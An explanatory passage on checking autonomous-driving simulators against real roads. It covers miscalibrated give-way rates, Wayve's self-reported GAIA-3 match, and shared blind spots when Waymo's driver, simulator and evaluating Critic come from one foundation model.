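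The ground truth for a prediction is harder to define. A team can compare a replay with the recording while it follows the original drive, but once the car takes a different action, no recording shows how other road users would have reacted. Several futures may then be plausible, so the team can call a prediction wrong only if it is impossible or comes up too often or too rarely.

For example, suppose other drivers give way to a merging car 70% of the time on real roads but 95% of the time in simulation, although each simulated scene looks realistic. If the car crashes in 1% of merges where the other driver doesn't give way, the real crash rate is 0.3% and the simulated rate is 0.05%, one sixth of the real rate. The useful parameter is the share of drivers who give way, and the guide word is "more".

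Developers compare simulation with real driving. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve reports that tests with its GAIA-3 model closely match real results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. These are the company's own early findings, and a close match on ordinary roads may not extend to the rare scenes where simulation is most useful.

The driving system and its simulator can also share a weakness. Waymo's driver, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all derive from the same foundation model. If that model had learned little about wheelchair users, the driver might handle them badly, the simulator might rarely generate them, and the Critic might fail to flag the errors. A team could apply the guide words "no" and "less" to each kind of road user in the generated scenes, then compare how often each kind appears there and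 in human-labelled recordings of real streets.
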